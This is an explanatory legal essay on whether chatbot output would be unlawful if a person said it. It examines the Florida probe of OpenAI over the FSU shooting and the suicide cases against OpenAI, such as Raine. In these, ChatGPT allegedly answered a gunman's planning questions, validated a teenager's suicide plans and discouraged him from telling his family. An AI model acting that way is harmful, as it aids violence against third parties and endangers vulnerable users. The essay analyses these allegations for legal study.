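# Would It Be Unlawful If a Person Said It? The Human-Speaker Test for AI Outputs

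## The question and the law behind it

Under the human-speaker test, an AI output counts as wrongful if a person who said the same words in the same setting would have acted unlawfully. Legislators, prosecutors, scholars and AI developers all use some version of the test, often without naming it. James Uthmeier, the attorney general of Florida, used a blunt version on 21 April 2026, when he opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

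### The Florida State University case

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, an FSU student, with murder and attempted murder and are seeking the death penalty. He has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due in October 2026 but should now begin on 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reported that court filings put more than 200 AI messages into evidence.

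Some of those messages are public. According to ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026), Ikner asked how many victims it usually takes for a school shooting to reach the media, then asked about three or more at FSU. ChatGPT replied that such a shooting would almost certainly get national coverage. Ikner then asked about 12-gauge shotguns and Glock pistols and how their safeties work, and finally when the student union is busiest. The answers were detailed and technical. Investigators say he used a shotgun and a Glock.

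Uthmeier's account is harsher. According to Newsday, he said the chatbot advised Ikner on guns and ammunition, and on the time and place that would offer the most potential victims. Saying when a building is crowded answers an ordinary question, but saying when a gunman would find the most victims is advice about killing. Which description fits depends on how much of the earlier conversation one counts. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that the queries need not have raised alarm, because a person afraid of school shootings might well ask what would follow one at FSU, and because nobody knows whether ChatGPT retained the earlier chats. That argument is stronger for questions scattered over separate chats than for a sequence that moves from victim counts to firearms to crowds.

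Uthmeier cited the law on aiding and abetting. As his office summarised it, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" another person in a crime may count as a principal if that crime is committed or attempted, and is then just as responsible as the perpetrator. A person who only talked could therefore face a murder charge, and Uthmeier told reporters that his prosecutors would have brought one against a person at the other end of the screen. He conceded that "ChatGPT is not a person" and that his office was entering "uncharted territory". OpenAI's spokeswoman, Kate Waters, replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources across the internet and had not encouraged or promoted anything illegal or harmful.

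The criminal investigation was still open in early September 2026, with no charges reported. That month, Uthmeier said he would push for a new law with criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). He may want a new law because he is unsure that existing law covers OpenAI, or he may simply want a clearer rule or a heavier penalty.

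In a separate civil suit, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 under consumer-protection law. That suit does not allege murder. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Later that month, Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Victims have also sued, including Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the two people killed, whose complaint Martin describes in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. By late October, OpenAI had asked a federal court to dismiss three of the victims' suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information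 and that ChatGPT is not a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported.

### "Would be unlawful" and "is unlawful"

Uthmeier's sentence is a conditional, and its condition is false because no person said the words. "This would be unlawful if a person said it" is a claim about a hypothetical person whom the test puts in the AI's place, whereas "This is unlawful" is a claim about a real defendant. A prosecutor can therefore be right about the first claim and still have nobody to charge.

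ChatGPT cannot stand trial, so the possible defendants are OpenAI and the people who work there, none of whom typed the answers. A court would therefore have to attribute the output to a person or company, meaning hold them responsible for it. The law already has a way to attribute employees' conduct to their employer. If a worker on an OpenAI telephone line had coached a gunman, prosecutors could try to attribute both the worker's act and the worker's state of mind to the company. When the words come from a chatbot, there is no employee whose guilty mind prosecutors can attribute to the company.

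The subpoenas suggest that Uthmeier's office hopes to find a substitute in what people at OpenAI knew and what they did about it. They demand OpenAI's policies and training materials on user threats, its rules on reporting crimes to the police, and organisation charts listing its executives and senior managers on particular dates. Uthmeier said he was considering criminal liability for the corporation itself, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). OpenAI's defence in one of the private suits addresses the same questions. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

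The human-speaker test can also miss unlawful conduct. A company may break consumer-protection law by how it markets a chatbot to children, even if a person could lawfully say everything the chatbot says.

### Crimes, torts and licensing breaches

Lawyers would class speech as unlawful if it amounts to a crime, a civil wrong or a breach of a licensing law. A crime is a wrong against the public. The state prosecutes it, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can send the speaker to prison. Threatening to kill someone is a crime of speech, and so is persuading someone to commit murder.

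A civil wrong, or tort, is a matter between private parties. Defamation, the publication of a damaging falsehood about someone, is the standard example. The injured person sues, usually for money, and need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. This burden of proof is lower than in a criminal case, so a family can win damages on evidence that would not support a conviction.

Licensing law works differently from both. It reserves certain work, such as diagnosing illness or advising on a legal case, for people who hold a licence. Doing that work without one is a breach (unauthorised practice), even if the advice is correct and the client is happy with it. Licensing boards and courts can order the speaker to stop, and in many American states unauthorised practice is also a crime, so the categories overlap. Suppose a man with no medical licence treats a diabetic for a fee and,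 hoping to inherit her house, tells her to stop taking insulin. If she dies, that one statement could lead to a murder charge, a suit from her children and a charge of practising medicine without a licence.

### The elements of a wrong

Words are seldom unlawful by themselves. Lawyers divide a wrong into elements, each of which the accuser must prove. Five elements recur in wrongs committed by speech: the words, the circumstances, the speaker's state of mind, causation and harm. Few wrongs require all five. A threat can be a crime even if the victim is not physically harmed, and unauthorised practice of a profession can usually be proved without showing any harm.

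The Florida case shows how much the elements after the first one matter. The words are on record, and the harm is beyond dispute. The circumstances include who the listener was and what he had already said. Telling a new student when the student union is busiest is kind, but telling a man who has just asked about victim counts is a different act.

OpenAI's point about public information is an argument about causation, since answers that Ikner could have found elsewhere in a minute may have changed little. The argument helps OpenAI more in a tort suit, where the plaintiff generally has to show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, than in a criminal case. The criminal law of complicity is less demanding. For example, a lookout is still an accomplice even if the burglars turn out not to need one.

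That leaves the mental element, the state of mind that a legal rule requires. The summary of Florida law in Uthmeier's press release doesn't mention one, but Florida's standard jury instruction on principals requires the defendant to have had a conscious intent that the criminal act be done. A gun-shop assistant who answers questions about safeties and suspects nothing is not a murderer, even if the customer then kills someone. So the person in "if ChatGPT were a person" would be a murderer only if that person intended the shooting to happen. Uthmeier's comparison assumes this intent, but the published logs don't show whether such a person would have had it.

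### The ladder of mental elements

American criminal law usually ranks mental elements from most to least blameworthy, in an order based largely on the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Tort law uses similar levels. The table uses the example of a dinner host whose guest has a peanut allergy. The guest asks about the sauce, and in every row the host falsely answers that it contains no nuts.

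| Mental element | State of mind | The host |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wants the harm | Knows about the peanuts and hopes the guest falls ill |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain of the harm without aiming at it | Knows about the peanuts and lies to avoid cooking a second dish |
| Recklessness | Sees a serious risk and goes ahead | Remembers that this brand often contains peanuts and does not check |
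| Negligence | Misses a risk that a reasonable person would have seen | Never thinks of reading the label |
| Strict liability | Makes no difference | Read the label, but the label was wrong; the sauce's maker may have to pay, however careful it was |

The legal position changes with every row, even though the words stay the same. In the top row, the host may be guilty of a serious violent crime. In the bottom row, the host has done nothing wrong, and responsibility moves to the manufacturer under product liability, the rule that makers and sellers are liable for harm from defective products.

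Strictly speaking, the last two rungs are not states of mind. Negligence is an objective standard. A court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done, and it need not consider what the defendant was thinking. The lower rungs are therefore much easier to apply to a machine than the upper ones. Lawyers have proposed several ways to supply an AI's missing intent, but none is settled.

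To win a negligence claim, the plaintiff must first show that the defendant owed a duty of care. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, discusses *Yania v. Bigan*, a 1959 Pennsylvania case in which a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where he drowned. The court held that the operator owed him no duty, because an adult in full possession of his faculties can decide for himself what to make of another person's words. Tone, who writes for the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, concludes that courts should treat most chatbot advice as they would treat advice from a stranger. The human-speaker test favours the AI company here, since it would not be liable for advice that a person could give without liability. But the reasoning in *Yania* depends on the listener being a competent adult, so it helps a company much less when the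 user is a child or in a mental-health crisis.

### What the First Amendment leaves open to punishment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and American courts read it to protect most speech, including much that is false, hateful or dangerous. It limits private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court reasoned that a state uses its power when it awards damages for speech, even in a suit between private parties. Tone gives the example of two mushroom hunters who relied on an encyclopedia's descriptions, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, and in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* a federal appeals court rejected their product-liability and negligence claims, partly out of concern for the free exchange of ideas.

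The exceptions to this protection that matter for chatbots include incitement, true threats and defamation. Incitement is the narrowest. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish a call to break the law only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to do so. A true threat is a serious expression of an intent to commit unlawful violence, and since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) prosecutors must show that the speaker was at least reckless about whether the words would seem threatening. A public official suing for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, while a private person generally must prove at least negligence.

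The fourth exception is speech integral to criminal conduct, which covers words that are part of carrying out a crime. Tone's example is a stranger who learns that you plan to rob a particular bank, coaches you through the robbery and suggests where to stash the money. If the Florida case fits any exception, it fits this one, since the published logs don't show ChatGPT urging Ikner to shoot. The nearest precedent is probably *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that case, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, and Tone argues that a company does not aid and abet a crime merely by failing to prevent misuse.

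Each of these exceptions requires proof of a mental state, either under the Constitution or as an element of the underlying crime. A law that punished chatbot output without such proof could therefore conflict with the First Amendment, if the output counts as protected speech. Courts have not settled whether it does, or whether Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post, covers text that a company's own model generates.

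Other countries limit speech differently, largely because their constitutions write the limits into the guarantee of free expression. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows "reasonable limits" on expression if the government can justify them in a free and democratic society. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds both Britain and Germany, permits restrictions necessary to protect interests such as health and the reputation of others. Judges applying these texts weigh the speech against the competing interest, while American judges more often ask whether the speech falls within a recognised exception. Germany's Basic Law goes further and names the protection of young people and personal honour as limits, and the German criminal code punishes plain insult. China's constitution also promises freedom of speech, but it subordinates citizens' rights to the interests of the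 state and society, and Chinese courts do not strike down unconstitutional statutes. The result of the human-speaker test therefore depends on the country whose law is applied. Calling a stranger an idiot may be a crime in Berlin but almost certainly is not one in Boston, so a chatbot's use of the same insult may fail the test in Berlin even though it passes in Boston.

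## Which person are we imagining?

The country whose law applies is only one of the things that "if a person said it" leaves open. The phrase doesn't settle who the person is, what that person knows and wants, or how he or she is related to the listener. Any of these can reverse the verdict, so it helps to write the human-speaker test out as a procedure:

1. Fix the words and the setting, including the earlier conversation, what the user has disclosed and how the company presents the chatbot.
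2. Replace the AI with an imagined speaker, who has a stated role, knowledge, state of mind and relation to the listener.
3. Apply the law of a named jurisdiction to that person.
4. Read off the verdict. If the imagined speaker would have acted unlawfully, the output counts as wrongful.

The procedure ends before attribution, so it doesn't determine who should pay or go to prison. Lawyers routinely apply the law to a described person, but they have no settled method for choosing which person to describe, and many disputes about the test are about that choice.

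### Five people say the same thing

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her epilepsy tablets make her dizzy and asks what she can do. The chatbot's answer includes "you could stop taking the tablets". She stops that evening. Two days later she has a severe seizure, which sudden withdrawal from epilepsy medicine can cause, and breaks her hip. The table gives the likely American verdicts if a person had said the same words carelessly, wishing her no harm.

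| Imagined speaker | Duty of care towards her | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger on a train | None | Lawful |
| A friend | Usually none, unless the friend has taken charge of her care | Usually lawful |
| Her doctor | The care of a competent doctor | Malpractice, if a competent doctor would have lowered the dose gradually |
| A pharmacy's employee | A pharmacist owes professional care; a cashier's duty is less certain | Negligence by a pharmacist who gave no warning about stopping suddenly; the pharmacy would probably have to pay |
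| The author of a health book | Generally none to individual readers | Usually lawful |

The duty of care explains most of these differences. Jane Bambauer, who directs a First Amendment project at the University of Florida, argued in a 2023 essay that courts will decide whether AI companies owe users a duty mainly by looking at the relationship between them. According to *Negligent AI Speech*, a summary of the essay by the university's College of Journalism and Communications, strangers have little reason to trust one another about health, so a court that saw the parties as strangers would probably treat the output like a book or a social-media post. A specialised medical system might instead count as a virtual physician, with a physician's duties. Bambauer would have courts initially presume that AI output in general resembles search results or mass media.

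In a relationship like the doctor's, words alone can be enough for liability. A speaker on a Hoover Institution podcast mentioned cases against people, such as doctors, who used "pure speech", knew the listener was likely to harm herself, and had a duty to protect her.

An AI company's lawyers would most like to compare the chatbot to a health book's author. The mushroom case that Tone recounts helps them only partly, because it protected a publisher, and the author who wrote the mistaken passage is a step closer to the harm. A book also gives every reader the same sentence, whereas the chatbot was answering a woman who had just described her tablets and symptoms. Comparing it to an author leaves out part of the setting that the procedure fixed at the start. That is a strong reason to reject the comparison for personal advice, but it would be a much weaker one if she had only asked how epilepsy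 drugs work.

The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter of the state's code, suggests a better way to choose. It classes some conversations with AI as high-risk, including those that offer personalised advice, such as medical advice, on which someone could reasonably rely for a significant personal decision. The legislature wrote this definition for a disclosure rule, but personalisation and reasonable reliance are also sensible grounds for imagining a professional. The answer about the tablets is personalised. Whether someone could reasonably rely on it depends partly on how the company advertised the chatbot.

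No speaker in the table has the same information as a general-purpose chatbot. Its training data probably include more pharmacology than the friend or the cashier has read, but it has only the woman's messages to go on, while her doctor has her records. We could imagine a matching speaker, such as someone who has read the leaflet for every drug and has just heard her question. That person would know that stopping suddenly is dangerous and would have good reason to mention it. But they would still be a stranger to her, and knowledge alone doesn't create a duty.

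The table also assumes that the stranger is careless. If he knows about her epilepsy and hopes that she will have a seizure, he may have committed a serious crime with the same six words. A transcript doesn't show which state of mind to imagine, so Uthmeier had to supply the intent himself when he compared ChatGPT to a murderer. Some legislators specify part of the comparison. Britain's Online Safety Act uses the state of mind of whoever may be assumed to control the bot, and under New York bill S7263 the imagined speaker is a person practising a profession without a licence.

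The choice of person can matter even when the advice is right. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, argues that a company whose chatbot answers medical questions directly is practising medicine without a licence. He also suggests that the company should be responsible for answers that would be malpractice from a doctor. He is imagining an unlicensed person in the first case and a licensed one in the second. If the woman's tablets are lamotrigine and her side effect is a rash, which can be dangerous, a doctor might well tell her to stop taking them at once. The doctor would have done nothing wrong, but an unlicensed person who gave the same correct advice may have broken the licensing law.

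Jurisdiction can affect what the imagined speaker must do next. If the woman types that a seizure is starting, a person in Berlin who could easily get help and doesn't may be guilty of a crime under Germany's duty to assist in emergencies. A stranger in Boston generally has no such duty.

A case similar to the tablets example has already occurred. On 9 December 2025, a group of state attorneys general (2025) wrote to thirteen AI companies about harmful chatbot conversations. In one, a bot told the user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed mental-health medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. The attorneys general cited criminal laws against encouraging crimes and corrupting minors, and laws against giving mental-health advice without a licence. The stranger's defence is much weaker here than in the case of the woman with epilepsy, because the account was a child's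 and the instructions for hiding the advice are hard to explain innocently.

### Floor, ceiling and parity

People who agree on whether a statement would be unlawful coming from a person can still disagree about what that means for AI. If the test is a floor, AI must follow at least the rules that apply to a person, and legislators may add stricter ones. If it is a ceiling, legislators may not demand more of AI than of a person, so an AI may say whatever a person may lawfully say. Full parity treats the test as both, so the same rules apply to AI and to people.

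The difference matters when speech is lawful from a person yet harmful from a machine. Suppose the right comparison for the tablets answer is the stranger, so the answer passes the test. If the test is only a floor, a legislature could still require chatbots to warn users against stopping medicine suddenly. If it is a ceiling, that requirement goes too far, because strangers on trains don't have to give warnings. Under full parity, the company escapes liability and the legislature can't require the warning.

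Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, gives the best-known argument for the floor. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) writes that speech the First Amendment leaves unprotected is unprotected "whether its source is a human being or AI". His examples include bribery, extortion, false commercial advertising, criminal solicitation and libel. He concludes that a government could probably require developers to keep their systems from spreading such speech. The attorneys general also use the law for people as a floor. They want developers to comply with civil and criminal law and to do much more, such as submitting to outside audits and separating safety decisions from revenue decisions.

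Sunstein also partly supports a ceiling. He imagines a law that forbids AI to say anything negative about the president. He thinks AI has no more constitutional rights than a toaster, but that the law would still be invalid because it violates the rights of people who want to read the output. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government had refused a visa to Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. As a foreigner seeking entry, Mandel had no First Amendment right to come. The Supreme Court accepted that the academics' right to hear him was at stake, but ruled for the government because of Congress's broad power over immigration. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also relies on the right to information to answer critics who stress that no human is speaking.

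The ceiling is a presumption that the government can sometimes overcome. Lyons (2026) explains in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that rules aimed at a chatbot's message would face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. He expects courts to strike down most such rules, even those against self-harm and pro-anorexia messages. Rules on privacy or disclosure would more likely face a milder test. On this view, Utah could much more easily require a company to disclose that its chatbot is a machine than ban the sentence about the tablets.

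Salib (2024) rejects the ceiling. He argues that nobody with First Amendment rights communicates anything when a chatbot produces text, because the AI has no such rights and neither its creator nor its user has conceived or endorsed the particular ideas in the output. Sunstein's argument doesn't need a speaker with rights, so the main question is whether listeners have rights even when there is no speaker at all. *Mandel* is weaker support for that than it first appears. Mandel had no right to enter the country, but he had opinions he wanted to express, and nobody is in that position when a chatbot answers.

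In *Does Artificial Intelligence Have the Right to Freedom of Speech?*, a shorter version of his argument, Sunstein rejects full parity, adding that free countries need not treat words from AI in the same way as words from people. MacCarthy endorses full parity for liability, arguing that a company should be liable whenever a human adviser would be and should have any free-speech defence that the human would have.

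The choice of imagined speaker matters much more under full parity. If the test is only a floor and a court wrongly picks the stranger, the legislature can correct the mistake with a new rule, but under full parity it cannot. That is a good reason to prefer the floor while nobody agrees on whom to imagine. The constitutional ceiling applies only to governments, so a developer may hold its own chatbot to a stricter standard. Proposals for law-following AI, which would train systems to refuse unlawful acts, treat human law as a minimum.

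### Whether the harm is the same

The simplest argument for the test is that much of the law on harmful speech exists to protect listeners and third parties. The woman's hip is broken whether a chatbot or a cashier suggested that she stop her tablets, so the reason for the law should still apply when the speaker is a machine.

People act on words partly because of who says them. A woman who hears "you could stop taking the tablets" from a man on a train will probably check with someone else. She may not check if she reads it in a fluent AI answer that also explains, correctly, how the drug works. Or she may trust a machine less than she would a person. The harm is the same once she has acted, but the chance that she acts may be quite different. The imagined speaker should therefore be someone she would have relied on about as much as she relied on the AI.

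Another difficulty for Sunstein's version of the argument is that words alone don't make speech unprotected. Whether a falsehood about a senator is libel depends on the speaker's state of mind, so anyone who calls a chatbot's output libel is already assuming a state of mind. Sunstein answers this partly by separating the remedies. Once speech is unprotected, he thinks, a court may order a company to stop its AI from producing it, even if nobody at the company knew about it. Whether anyone must pay damages or face punishment may depend on what the people responsible did and whether they were reckless or negligent. This helps with an injunction, but it doesn't explain how to classify the output if the classification depends on what a speaker knew.

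### Rules already enacted

Supporters can also point out that the test needs no new code of machine ethics. Legislatures and courts have already decided which threats, lies and bad advice to punish, and companies can look up those decisions. Sunstein calls much of the subject "the law of the horse", a phrase Judge Frank Easterbrook made famous in a 1996 article on cyberspace. Easterbrook argued that general legal principles can govern a new subject without a special body of law.

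A legislature can't just enact the human-speaker test. Sunstein imagines a statute that forbids generative AI to produce any speech that the First Amendment leaves unprotected, and warns that it might be unconstitutionally vague, because the doctrine is so complex that people could not tell in advance what would make them criminals. A usable law has to specify the wrong it prohibits, and usually the kind of speaker it covers.

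Existing rules also reflect how people behave. The law can ignore medical remarks between strangers because few people ask strangers about their medicine. If millions of people ask chatbots such questions, the old rule may still be right, but the fact that it has lasted a long time is no longer much evidence for it.

### Automation as an escape

The third argument is about incentives. If a pharmacy must pay when its pharmacist gives dangerous advice, it shouldn't be able to avoid paying by replacing the pharmacist with software. Utah and California have both passed laws against one way of doing this, which is to blame the AI.

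Utah acted first, when its legislature passed *S.B. 149* in 2024. Under the current text, "it is not a defense" to a violation that generative AI "made the violative statement", "undertook the violative act" or "was used in furtherance of the violation". The rule covers only statutes that the state's consumer-protection division enforces. It would probably apply if a supplement shop's chatbot falsely told customers that they could replace their epilepsy tablets with the shop's capsules. It might not help the woman who asked a free, general-purpose chatbot and bought nothing.

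A companion rule in Utah's criminal code, *Utah § 76-2-107* (2024), allows a conviction if someone commits an offence with the aid of generative AI, or "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" an AI to commit it. That plainly covers a user who tells a chatbot to threaten a neighbour, but it fits much less well when a developer's chatbot gives bad advice nobody asked for.

California's rule is broader. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which began as AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not raise the defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, described it as "operatively a single sentence".

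The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had won with the defence that lawmakers were ruling out, and gave one example of a company that had tried it. Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay a passenger $812.02 over a discount that the chatbot had wrongly promised.

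The industry groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet still objected to AB 316, calling it premature and predicting more liability and less innovation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also feared that courts would read the bill as barring any evidence about how an AI had behaved. The final statute expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and the Children's Advocacy Institute wrote that Senate amendments had removed the opposition.

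Each state's "no defence" rule removes one excuse but still requires the accuser to prove everything else, so neither rule is the human-speaker test. The company that answered the woman with epilepsy could not tell a California court that its model had acted alone. It could still argue that it owed her no more than an author owes a reader, or that she was so dizzy that she would have stopped anyway.

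Ryan Abbott makes the most ambitious form of the argument in his 2020 book *The Reasonable Robot*. He proposes a principle of AI legal neutrality, under which "the law should not discriminate between AI and human behavior". After an accident, a court would ask whether a person who did what the AI did would have fallen below the standard of a reasonable person. If so, the manufacturer would pay. The AI would have no rights or liability of its own.

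Abbott's reasoning also weakens the argument about escape, because manufacturers of AI would still face product liability without his principle. He wants to replace product liability with negligence, a more lenient rule, to improve safety. If self-driving cars crash less often than people do, a stricter rule for the cars makes them more expensive and keeps worse drivers on the road. So treating AI like a person can reduce a company's liability. The woman with epilepsy might do better by arguing that the chatbot was a defective product, if a court accepted that it was a product.

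Driving is also an easier case than advice. We clearly should imagine a human driver, and we can compare crash rates. A chatbot could be standing in for any of the five people in the table, and nobody records how often friends give bad advice. Abbott offers neutrality only as a default that legislators may abandon for good reason, and uncertainty about whom to imagine seems to be one.

He expects the comparison eventually to reverse. Once self-driving cars almost never crash, he argues, courts should hold human drivers to the cars' standard. By the same logic, a court might one day find a pharmacist negligent for omitting a warning that any chatbot would have given.

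## Encouraging suicide

England stopped treating suicide as a crime in 1961, and nearly every American state has done the same. Someone who urges another person towards suicide is therefore usually not an accomplice to a crime, and the law on aiding and abetting that Uthmeier cited in Florida doesn't apply. A state can punish the speaker only if it has a specific offence of encouraging or assisting suicide, or if a court is willing to treat the words as a form of homicide.

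### What a person may not say

Massachusetts had no specific offence of encouraging suicide in July 2014, when Conrad Roy killed himself at 18 with the encouragement of Michelle Carter, who was 17. They communicated mainly by text and telephone, and Carter knew that Roy had a history of mental illness and had attempted suicide before, according to LexPlug's case summary, *Commonwealth v. Carter*. Prosecutors charged her with involuntary manslaughter, which in Massachusetts includes causing a death by wanton or reckless conduct. Her lawyers objected that she had only used words. *Commonwealth v. Carter* (Cordy, 2016), the ruling of the state's highest court, let the prosecution continue because a jury could find that the "coercive quality" of those words had overwhelmed whatever willpower Roy had left.

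Prosecutors relied on Carter's texts in the days before the death and on a telephone call during the attempt. The trial judge, who sat without a jury, convicted her in 2017 because of the call. When Roy became frightened and stopped, Carter told him to go back, and she then did nothing to get help. Nobody recorded the call, so the main evidence of it was a message Carter later sent to a friend. In a chatbot case, the company may have a record of the whole conversation.

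Writing for the same court in *Commonwealth v. Carter*, Kafker (2019) upheld the conviction and ruled that the First Amendment did not protect words integral to manslaughter. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Carter wanted Roy to die, because recklessness was enough. Massachusetts courts allow prosecutors to prove recklessness by showing what a reasonable person who knew the same facts would have realised. The standard is therefore more objective than for most crimes of speech.

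William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse in Minnesota, was more calculating than Carter but had more success on appeal. He posed online as a suicidal young woman and made false suicide pacts with people he met. Two of them, Mark Drybrough in England and Nadia Kajouji in Canada, killed themselves. Minnesota law set a maximum of 15 years in prison for anyone who "intentionally advises, encourages, or assists" a suicide, according to Verdict (2014), a legal commentary site. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the state's supreme court struck out "advises" and "encourages" but kept "assists". According to JURIST (2014), the court considered the ban on assisting narrowly drawn to serve the state's interest in preserving life.

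The court worried that a ban on advising or encouraging would catch people who merely supported someone else's decision. Assisting is more direct because it means providing what the other person needs, which can be done with words. According to a case summary by Midpage, assisting includes instructing a specific person in methods of suicide. One judge dissented, arguing that the state could not punish assistance that consisted only of speech. The case returned to the trial court, which convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting Drybrough's suicide.

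An organisation can also commit this crime. In the Minnesota Court of Appeals' *State of Minnesota v. Final Exit Network, Inc* (2016), the defendant was a right-to-die group that had guided members who were considering suicide, and a jury had found the group itself guilty. Because its volunteers were human, the case doesn't settle what would happen if software had given the guidance.

The Massachusetts and Minnesota courts disagreed about the exception for speech integral to a crime. Minnesota's judges refused to apply it because suicide is not a crime, while the Massachusetts judges applied it by treating manslaughter as the crime. The Massachusetts reasoning is somewhat circular, since Carter's words were most of what made her conduct manslaughter. In 2020 the US Supreme Court declined to review her conviction, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

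English law is broader than either in that prosecutors need not show that anyone died or attempted suicide, so the causation problem in *Carter* does not arise. It is narrower in that they must prove intent, and recklessness is not enough. Section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961, as amended in 2009, makes it an offence to do an act that is capable of encouraging or assisting suicide and is intended to do so. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

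In Germany, encouraging an adult who freely decides on suicide is generally not a crime, because a person can be an accomplice only to someone else's unlawful act. If the listener is a child or is too ill to decide freely, a court may treat the speaker as having killed the victim through the victim's own act.

American families have also brought civil suits over songs. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records sued the singer and his record company. A California appeals court rejected the claim because the lyrics were not a call to immediate suicide, and so were not incitement, and because the death was not foreseeable enough to give the defendants a duty of care. A suit against the band Judas Priest over an alleged subliminal message failed at trial in Nevada in 1990.

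These cases probably help OpenAI less than they seem to. The *McCollum* court distinguished an earlier California case, *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a radio station was held liable for a driver's death. Teenagers were racing to reach a travelling disc jockey during the station's live contest, and two of them forced the driver off the road. Osbourne, by contrast, had recorded his song years earlier for the general public. A chatbot that responds within seconds to what one boy has just written is more like the disc jockey.

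### Applying the test to the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, he had started using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with schoolwork. Their civil claims include wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. The accounts of the chats that follow, in this case and the later ones, are allegations.

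Criminal law can still matter in a civil suit of this kind. California makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to commit suicide, and its unfair-competition law lets plaintiffs rely on a business's breach of other laws. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, filed in November 2025 over the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, the plaintiffs make an accusation that closely follows the criminal statute. They accuse the company of deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide, according to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a review by the law firm McGuireWoods.

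For Adam's case, the human-speaker test uses a hypothetical adult friend who exchanged the same messages with him over the same months and knew his age and his plans. The table gives the likely criminal verdict for each type of message, assuming this friend wanted him to die.

| Alleged output | California | Massachusetts | Minnesota | England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating his plan | Possibly a felony | Manslaughter only if it overcame his will and caused his death | No crime | Crime |
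| Discouraging him from telling his family | Possibly a felony, as part of a larger effort | Evidence of coercion, but probably not enough alone | Probably no crime | Probably a crime |
| Practical help | Felony | Manslaughter, if it caused his death | Felony | Crime |
| Failing to interrupt | Usually no crime | Possibly manslaughter, if the friend had created the danger | Usually no crime | Usually no crime |

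The friend could be imprisoned in London for a message of support that could be constitutionally protected in Minneapolis. California law is less certain than its statute suggests. The *McCollum* court read the offence as requiring intent and direct participation in the events leading to the suicide, and a California court might also share the Minnesota court's doubts about punishing mere encouragement.

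Now suppose the friend was reckless and kept agreeing with Adam despite an obvious risk. The suicide statutes in California, Minnesota and England would not apply, because all three require intent. Massachusetts, which has no special suicide offence, could still prosecute. Nobody has shown that a chatbot intends anything, so the comparison with a person may be easiest to complete in Massachusetts.

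Validation is the hardest type of message to classify from a transcript. Florida alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT told Adam it would not try "to talk you out of your feelings", Radio Royal reported. A good counsellor might say something similar, because accepting a person's feelings is an ordinary way to keep him talking. Approving a plan for suicide is different, and the Raines allege that by April ChatGPT was also validating Adam's plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

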